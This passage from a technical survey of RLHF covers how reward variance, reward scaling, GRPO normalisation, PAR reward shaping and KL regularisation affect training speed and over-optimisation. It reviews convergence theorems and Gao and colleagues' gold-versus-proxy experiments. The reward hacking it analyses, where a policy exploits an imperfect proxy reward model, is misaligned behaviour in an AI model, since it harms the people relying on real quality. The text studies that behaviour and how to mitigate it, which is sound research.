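The theorem assumes bounded rewards and training that starts from the reference policy and follows exact gradients in infinitesimally small steps. Time then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The proof shows that the variance, including the KL term, grows at a rate of at most 24L²J² times the variance to the power 4/3. The variance therefore cannot become unbounded before time 1/(8L²J²V^(1/3)), and until then the parameters can move only a limited distance.

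This is a lower bound on training time, so low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. The constants make the bound too loose to predict how long a real run will take. With J = 1, responses of up to 512 tokens and a variance of 0.1, the minimum time for a gain of 0.1 is about 10⁻⁸, or roughly a tenth of one plain gradient step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷.

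*MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update, proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The constant of proportionality depends on the model and can be small. In the two-response example, a small exact step improves the reward by the learning rate times p(1 − p) times the variance, so the constant shrinks as the good response gets rarer.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on how the model orders responses. Moving all the scores closer together without changing their order reduces their variance but leaves accuracy unchanged. Razin and colleagues used this to prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the gold reward than one that misranks almost every pair. The faster reward model in the proof gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. It is fast only if the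 initial policy sometimes produces that response, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. These two results apply to a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response.

### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs it had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but its rewards had low variance. They then trained the policy with RLOO for up to six epochs, with three runs per reward model.

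| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

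After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation with the gain in gold reward to 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did.

The result for proxy reward held up better in further experiments than the result for gold reward.

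| Setting | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Each correlation is based on only six reward models. Among the five ordinary proxies in the main experiment, variance also rises with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so either could explain their gains in gold reward. The low-variance model helps to separate the two, but it also changes the optimal policy. Razin and colleagues made it by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 1,000. On those prompts the optimal policy barely differs from the reference, so the policy would gain little there however long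 it trained.

The normalisation also affects the comparison. In the main experiment, each reward model's scores had a total variance of 1 over all sampled prompts and responses, so the reported reward variance is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. This share is about a quarter for the gold reward. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy choose a response. For the same β, a reward model with a larger share has larger reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, and the same change in the policy gives a larger gain in that reward model's units.

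The run with a different normalisation removes most of this problem by giving every reward model the same average variance within prompts. The correlation with proxy gain was still 0.94, which neither scale alone nor the theorem's average variance can explain. One possible cause is how unevenly the variance is distributed over prompts.

### Why a proxy can beat the gold reward early

In the first two epochs, training on some proxy rewards raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. For a small plain gradient step on a proxy, the change in gold reward is the learning rate times the sizes of the proxy and gold gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. Training on the proxy therefore raises the gold reward faster if the proxy gradient is large enough to make up for its slightly different direction. If the proxy gradient is twice as large as the gold gradient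 and the cosine is 0.7, the gold reward rises 1.4 times as fast as it would in direct training.

This advantage lasts only while the directions agree. As the policy starts to produce responses that the proxy scores too highly, the cosine shrinks and can turn negative. Razin and colleagues found that in longer runs the gold reward levelled off sooner with a proxy and sometimes fell.

Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to diverge less from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. At the same gold reward, the policy trained with the accurate low-variance model was much closer to the reference than policies trained with less accurate models. Its gold reward rose slowly per training step but by more per nat of KL divergence, so comparing reward models at equal training time can favour a different model than comparing them at equal KL divergence.

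High reward variance does not guarantee that the gold reward will rise as much as the proxy reward. In experiments with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

### Multiplying the rewards

The simplest way to increase reward variance is to multiply every reward by a constant c, which multiplies the variance by c². The KL-regularised objective becomes

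c · E[r] − β · KL = c · ( E[r] − (β/c) · KL ).

The optimum is the one for β/c, as the exact solution implies, but the factor c in front makes every gradient c times larger than in a run with β/c. The two-response example, with a reward gap of 1 and equal reference probabilities, separates the two effects:

| Reward multiplier c | β | Optimal probability of better response | First gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
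| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 2.5 |

Multiplying both the rewards and β by 10 changes the speed of training but not the optimum, and under SGD it is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 10. If only the rewards are multiplied, the optimum changes too. AdamW cancels most of the change in gradient size, so in a typical run larger rewards mainly act like a smaller β.

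In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Scaling the rewards by a factor c multiplies the sampling noise as much as the signal, so it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Scaling did not change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest combining it with more samples per prompt, or training reward models to separate responses by a larger margin.

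### What normalisation changes

Subtracting the same number from all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the expected gradient or the optimum, but a well-chosen number reduces noise in the gradient estimates. Dividing all rewards by a single standard deviation s scales them by c = 1/s, which multiplies the effective β by s.

GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt. Ignoring sampling error, this changes the gradient in the two-response example from p(1 − p)g to √(p(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the reward gap g. Compressing the reward model's scores therefore doesn't slow GRPO, provided their order is preserved and they aren't so close that rounding or the small constant in the denominator matters. The gradient still shrinks when good responses are rare, but by less. At p = 0.001 it is 16 times smaller than at p = 0.5, compared with 250 times without the division.

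Dividing rewards by their standard deviation gives tiny score differences, which may be reward-model noise, as much influence as large ones. If GRPO keeps the KL term outside the reward, a standard deviation of 0.05 also reduces a β of 0.1 to an effective 0.005. The standard deviation changes as the policy changes, so the optimum moves during training.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain the benefit of normalisation in terms of curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives smaller steps on high-variance prompts, where a large step might overshoot, and larger steps on the others. Their upper bound on the remaining squared gradient equals the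 bound for unnormalised REINFORCE multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. The normalised bound is therefore lower when the average standard deviation is below 0.4, as it is when every prompt's success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The proof also assumes exact gradients, no KL term and no interference between prompts.

In experiments on mathematics problems, normalising rewards per prompt worked better than either no normalisation or a single global normalisation for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gains appeared mainly in the middle of training. With 7 billion parameters, there was no statistically clear difference. Because a program checked the answers, these experiments provide little evidence about over-optimisation of a learned reward model.

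*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the rewards within each group of responses before GRPO uses them. The method maximises the variance while keeping the mean, the allowed range and the order of the rewards, although it permits ties. It gives the top responses the maximum reward and the bottom ones the minimum, and any others share a single value in between. Suppose that rewards can range from 0 to 1 and four equally likely responses score 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4. Their new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises fortyfold, from 0.00625 to 0.25.

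GRPO then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the increase in scale. The normalised rewards were about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 before the change and are 1, 1, −1 and −1 after it. Only the shape of the distribution has changed, so a good response now gets the same reward as the best one. Yang and colleagues report that the method makes training significantly more efficient than standard GRPO, but the theorem about variance doesn't directly explain why.

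### Rewards that saturate

A different approach is to keep the signal strong early in training and weaken it as the score rises. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward with

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the probability that the new response beats the reference response. The slope of σ is greatest, at 0.25, when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training. It falls to 0.10 when the new response scores 2 points higher and to 0.02 at 4 points.

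PAR changes the optimum as well as the speed. Suppose a good response scores 4 points above the reference response and an overrated one scores 8 points above it. At β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, the unshaped reward multiplies the odds of the overrated response over the good one by e^800. With PAR the factor is about 34. If the reference policy produces the overrated response a thousand times less often than the good one, the good one is still about 29 times more likely at the optimum under PAR. But PAR also compresses real differences in quality among high-scoring responses.

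Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After one epoch, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's AlpacaEval 2 responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
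| Divided by running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The unshaped run clearly over-optimised, since its proxy reward kept rising while its win rate collapsed. Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at any moment, probably because the limits rise with the policy's mean score. Standardising has a similar weakness, because it can restore the signal's strength whenever the scores are close together.

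Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also performed well, which suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from smaller rewards. Near the start of training, PAR's slope of 0.25 has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.02, and the unshaped baseline had no such adjustment. Saturation mattered more in a second epoch, when the win rate fell under minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high under PAR.

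Sigmoid-like functions gave higher win rates when they were centred on the reference response's score. When the curve was shifted to the right, so that its slope was shallow at first and steep later, the model learned slowly and then over-optimised.

PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, the win rate under the unshaped reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the proxy reward rose. PAR ended at about 0.62, below DPO's 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works mainly by stabilising the critic, which GRPO lacks. GRPO's normalisation may also undo PAR's compression of the rewards. For a group of two responses, the normalised rewards are 1 and −1 with or without PAR.

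PAR had a limited effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. In these runs, practitioners could stop when the training reward levelled off. The best shape for the reward curve is still unknown. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability stopped tracking the judged win rate above about 0.8, but PAR's slope at that point is still 64% of its maximum.

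## Proved convergence rates for KL-regularised objectives

Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance sets a minimum training time. Other theorems show that, for simplified policies, a KL term can bring the policy close to the regularised optimum π* in few steps and with few preference labels. But π* itself can be a bad policy if the reward is wrong.

### Steps, labels and rates

Optimisation steps use computation, while preference labels require human or machine judgement. A run can take many steps on the same labels, so a method that needs fewer steps may not need fewer labels. Theorems about the number of steps often assume exact gradients, as if labels were unlimited, while theorems about the number of labels often assume that the learner can compute the exact best policy for an estimated reward, regardless of how many steps that takes.

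*Linear convergence* means that each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, ten steps cut the error about a thousandfold. Under *quadratic convergence*, each new error is at most a constant times the square of the previous error, so the error might fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. At a rate of *1/t*, the error after t steps is proportional to 1/t, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps.

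### How the KL term shrinks the error

The simplest case is a policy with a separate score, or logit, for every response. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. From the exact solution, the optimal logit is the reference logit plus r/β, apart from a constant that does not affect the probabilities. Consider the update

new logit = old logit + η · ( r − β · (old logit − reference logit) ),

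where η is the step size. The reward pushes the logit away from its reference value, and the KL term pulls it back in proportion to the distance already travelled. Rearranging gives

new logit = (1 − ηβ) · old logit + ηβ · optimal logit.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the optimal logit by 1 − ηβ, so convergence is linear. The distance halves every log 2 / (−log(1 − ηβ)) steps, which is 69 steps for ηβ = 0.01 and 693 for ηβ = 0.001.

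At a fixed η, training with a larger β therefore reaches its target sooner, but the target is closer to the reference. The table shows this for the earlier example of two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 1, using η = 0.01. It lists the log-odds of the better response (the gap between the two logits), with its probability in brackets.

| Steps | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
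| 69 | 0.50 (0.62) | 0.67 (0.66) |
| 693 | 1.00 (0.73) | 5.00 (0.993) |
| Limit | 1 (0.73) | 10 (above 0.9999) |

After 69 steps, the policy with β = 1 has covered half of its path and the policy with the smaller β only 7%, yet the latter has moved farther. Both take the same first step because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the reference policy. A larger β converges faster here only because it shortens the path.

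With an exactly known reward, a step size of η = 1/β reaches the optimum in a single step for any β, but such a large step is risky when the reward is noisy. If each reward estimate has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the logit error settles at about ησ²/(2β) when ηβ is small. A larger η therefore speeds up convergence but increases this variance, as does a smaller β.

### Convergence in preference games

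The same contraction appears in a harder problem, where preferences can be circular, so that no reward function fits them. In a *preference game*, two policies each answer a prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Each policy maximises its win rate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve this objective by changing alone. The reward for a response is now its win rate against the current policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does.

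Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, handle the moving target by looking ahead. EGPO first takes a trial step using win rates against the current policy. It then computes win rates against the trial policy and uses them for the real step, starting again from the original position. For a policy with a separate logit for each of N responses, they prove that after T updates

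E[ KL(π* ‖ π_T) ] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3N)/β,

where π* is the equilibrium, π_0 is the starting policy and σ measures the noise in each win-rate estimate. The first term has the half-lives calculated above. The second is a noise floor proportional to 1/β, below which the bound guarantees no further progress. With ten responses, β = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the floor is about 1.4 nats, so the guarantee can be weak even in a small problem.

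The bound uses the forward KL, with the optimum as its first argument. For the reverse KL, the noise floor is proportional to 1/(ηβ²), so reducing β tenfold at a fixed η raises the floor a hundredfold.

The theorem also requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1). With ten responses (N = 10) and β = 0.1, the shortest half-life this allows is 146 steps. There are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 Llama 3 tokens, so for those the shortest half-life would be over 10^510 steps. The theorem is useful for understanding how the KL term helps, but not for predicting the length of a real run.

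The earlier method Nash-MD converges more slowly than EGPO. Its error also shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step, but only down to order η/β, so it needs ever smaller steps to keep converging, and its overall rate is about 1/T. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), also an earlier method, matches EGPO's linear rate, but each update requires solving an inner optimisation problem.

In simulations with exact updates, EGPO's error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for ten epochs on safety prompts. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy in 77.4% of comparisons, against 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons with MPO, EGPO won only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the comparisons, so the test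 could not detect over-optimisation.

Linear convergence is possible without a KL term. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove it for the unregularised game after a burn-in. They argue that regularisation introduces a bias by moving the equilibrium. Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This rules out Bradley–Terry preferences with a single best response, since the equilibrium then gives that response probability 1.

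To approximate the equilibrium of the original game to within an error ε, EGPO needs a β proportional to ε. The contraction therefore weakens as ε shrinks, and the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε.

### How the choice of pairs changes DPO's rate

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how the choice of training pairs affects how fast DPO converges. They define the error for two responses as the true reward gap minus the implicit reward gap, and assume true rewards between 0 and 1. If both responses are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T, which is linear convergence. With their online sampler, which depends on the current policy, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence.

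| Steps | Uniform sampling | Online sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

These are upper bounds, but Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient. For each pair, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the true preference probability and the probability implied by the policy. When the error in the policy's implied reward gap is small, this difference is roughly the error times the slope of σ, plus a term in the squared error. The slope is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 and 0.20 at a gap of 1. Under uniform sampling, DPO therefore corrects some pairs faster than others, and no single learning rate can cancel all the errors at once.

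The remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to 1 divided by its slope. For a gap z, this equals

2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The constant 2 comes from uniformly drawn pairs. The exponentials come from pairs in which the sampler tilts one response towards high rewards and the other towards low ones. The true rewards are unknown, so the online sampler uses the policy's implicit rewards. With this sampler, all pairs have the same linear term, and a learning rate of 1/(β²N) removes it in one step, leaving only the squared error. The convergence rate is the same for every β because this learning rate grows as β shrinks.

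The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every response. An exact gradient averages over all pairs and uses their true preference probabilities, which nobody can do for a language model. With small gradient noise of scale σ, a version of the sampler that rejects some pairs reaches a typical error of at most 14σ in about log(1/σ) steps. Convergence down to the noise level is therefore linear rather than quadratic.

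For the practical test, Shi and colleagues approximated the sampler by mixing the logits of the current and reference policies. They trained for three iterations, generating new pairs each time. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Method | Safe-RLHF, iteration 2 | Safe-RLHF, iteration 3 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 2 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 3 |
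|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 70.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| On-policy DPO | 71.0 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Hybrid GSHF | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| New sampler | 71.9 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

The new sampler scored highest on both datasets, but it beat on-policy DPO by only 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point lead is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The results also do not look like a jump from linear to quadratic convergence. In the theory, vanilla and on-policy DPO both count as uniform sampling, yet the gap between them was larger than the gain from the new sampler. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so the experiment has no independent measure of quality.

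### How many labels regularised learning needs

Learning a good policy without regularisation generally takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in the objective. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL-regularised objective requires only about 1/(βε) samples when ε is small, where β is the KL coefficient. Their formulas contain η/ε, where η is 1/β, not a step size.

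The saving comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum, where a small error in the estimated reward changes the policy smoothly and the shortfall in J is roughly the squared error divided by β. In the two-response example at β = 1, misjudging the reward gap by 0.1 reduces J by about 0.001, and halving that error quarters the shortfall. The squared error of a reward estimate from n samples falls as 1/n, so the shortfall falls as 1/(βn). Without regularisation, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n.

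The advantage exists only when ε is smaller than β. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, up to shared factors. When β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these terms are 1,000 and 10,000. When β is also 0.01, both are 10,000, so regularisation does not reduce the number of samples needed.

Their guarantee also depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the reference policy's responses reveal errors in the reward. For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference on a single response may be at most D² times the average squared difference on the reference policy's responses. If two candidates differ only on a response that the reference produces once in a thousand times, D² is at least 1,000. The method first collects about D²/β² samples from the reference, fits a reward and computes an intermediate policy. It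 then collects about 1/(βε) samples from that policy. Poor coverage therefore increases only the first sample count.

The version for preference labels ignores any constant difference between candidate rewards on the same prompt, because preference labels depend only on reward gaps. It also multiplies both sample sizes by e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 for B = 1 and 22,000 for B = 10. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best-fitting candidate exactly.

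Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) later tightened the result for fixed datasets in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. They require only that the reference policy covers the optimal one, and they measure this coverage by C, the largest ratio π*/π_ref over all responses. For S prompts with A possible responses each, the shortfall after n scored responses is of order SAC/(βn) under strong regularisation and √(SAC/n) under weak regularisation. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better. Their pessimistic algorithm subtracts a larger margin from a response's estimated reward the less often the response appears in the data.

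*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 1/ε rate without using pessimism, and allows circular preferences. However, its bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which for rewards between 0 and 1 is the most by which a response's probability under the optimal policy can exceed its probability under the reference. This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10^43 at β = 0.01, so the guarantee is of little practical use at the values of β common in DPO.

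Online learners, which choose responses as they go, can be judged by their total shortfall over T rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves an upper bound on this shortfall that grows as log² T, with a factor of 1/β, and a nearly matching lower bound. Without regularisation, the shortfall can grow as √T.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extends the analysis to tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes. With K combinations of state and action and an effective task length of H steps, the number of samples is of order

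KH³ / ( ε · max{ε, β} ),

apart from logarithmic factors and a small minimum sample size. This matches a lower bound when ε is small enough. If β is only a device for approximating the unregularised optimum, it must shrink with ε, and the requirement returns to 1/ε². Liu assumes known rewards and counts the samples needed to learn how actions change the state. In plain text generation that is already known, because each token simply joins the context, so the result is more relevant to agents acting in an uncertain environment.

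Liu also proves that no data is needed when regularisation is very strong, because the reference policy is then close to optimal. In the two-response example at β = 10, the reference policy falls short of the optimum by about 0.0125, so a learner that returned it unchanged would meet a target of ε = 0.02 without any labels.

### Fresh labels in each round

The number of labels needed also depends on where the responses come from. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares offline DPO with a version that collects a new batch of labelled responses from the current policy in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to π*, and its responses then provide better information about π*. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a limit set by the batch size.

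The analysis uses C to measure the worst coverage within a distance R of the optimal parameters. To reduce the parameter error to ε, offline DPO needs about C/ε² labels in the worst case, while online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,100, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, that is about 110,000 labels offline and 4,900 online, leaving out constants, dimension and further logarithmic factors. Online DPO still needs a large first batch when coverage is poor, but it doesn't need that many labels again for every gain in precision. The analysis assumes that β is about 1/R and that the log-ratio of policy to reference is linear in a fixed set of features.

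### Fast convergence to a flawed target

The theorems about labels measure the shortfall under the reward that generated the labels. Enough labels remove the error that causes over-optimisation if that reward is the gold reward, the model is correct, and coverage is good. But Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. The theorems about steps take the reward or preference model as given, so they guarantee fast convergence even when that model is badly wrong.

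The earlier example with an overrated response (proxy reward 2, gold reward 0) shows the consequence. Apply the simple logit update with β = 0.1 and η = 0.01:

| Step | Remaining distance to the optimal logits | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 371 | 69% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 693 | 50% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1,203 | 30% | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 2,301 | 10% | 1.94 | 0.06 |
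| Limit | 0% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

In this idealised case, the distance shrinks by 0.1% at every step, and the rate does not show that quality peaks near step 371. The step size η affects only when over-optimisation begins. Raising it to 0.1 moves the peak to about step 37 without changing its height. Raising β above about 0.32 prevents over-optimisation, because the run converges before it reaches the peak and the gold reward never falls.

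## How over-optimisation is measured against KL divergence

In the example with the overrated response, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.61 nats whatever the step size. For this reason, researchers who study over-optimisation usually plot quality against KL divergence instead of training steps. The plot shows whether a control changes the policy's quality at a given distance from the reference, or only how quickly the policy moves along the same curve.

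In most experiments the curve rises, peaks and falls. Good evidence supports this shape across several training methods, but less evidence supports any exact formula. The KL divergence at which one algorithm peaks is a poor predictor of where another will peak.

### The gold-and-proxy design

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues published the experiment that later work has mostly copied. As the gold reward, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. For each pair of responses, it always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 labelled comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

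They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training: the unchanged policy writes n responses, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The standard formula for the resulting KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

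Finally, the gold model scored the responses. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation.

Because the gold model is correct by definition, any fall in gold reward must come from optimising an imperfect proxy. The design ignores the possibility that human labels don't match what people want. It may also make the proxies look more accurate than they are, since a proxy and the gold model can share errors that a person would notice.

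### Why the plots use a square root

The horizontal axis in these plots is usually d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, because the gain in reward is proportional to d for small changes. In the two-response example, raising the better response's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and raising it to 0.52 gives 0.0008 nats. Doubling the gain in reward quadruples the divergence and so doubles d.

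For larger changes there is an exact result, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove for the optimal policy π*. It follows from the exact solution, in which log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) equals r(x, y)/β minus a constant. Average both sides over responses from π*, then over responses from π_ref, and subtract. The constant cancels, leaving

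gain in reward = β · ( KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ).

In the two-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12, and the gain is 0.23. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL). For other distributions, the gain can deviate from this square-root relationship when the policy moves far from the reference. With two responses, for instance, the gain cannot exceed 0.5.

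These results describe the reward that training optimises. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although no formula fitted them well. Gold rewards followed the proxy rewards at first, then bent downwards.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

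reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the coefficients α and β used elsewhere. In both formulas, a larger b makes the peak earlier and lower.

For best-of-n, the slope a − 2bd is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is

dR/dd = a − b log d − b.

It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

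d = exp(a/b − 1),

and substituting this into the formula gives a peak reward of b · exp(a/b − 1).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The next table shows how much the peak moves as b changes. The values are illustrative, not fitted.

| b (with a = 1) | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone (nats) |
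|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

Because b appears in an exponent, a modest error in estimating it changes the predicted peak a lot, so it is risky to predict a safe KL budget from a few early checkpoints.

Missing the peak slightly costs little, however. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

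R = peak reward · x(1 − log x),

whatever a and b are. A policy with half the peak's KL divergence has 95% of the peak gain, and one with twice the divergence has 92%. For best-of-n the corresponding figures are 91% and 83%. A run that stops well short of the peak can therefore save much of the KL divergence and lose little quality.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from small divergences to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after seeing complete curves. This formula must be wrong near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse.

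### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave later and higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold *a* constant across proxy sizes, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Under the formula, even a small fall in *b* considerably extends the useful range of training.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass through 8,000 comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while four passes through 2,000 left it unchanged. The constants a and b did not follow a clean trend as the number of comparisons grew, so the experiment did not produce a scaling law for data.

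Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The difference between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to two kinds of error. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. The expected gold reward rises by only a fixed share of the rise in proxy reward,

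Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ),

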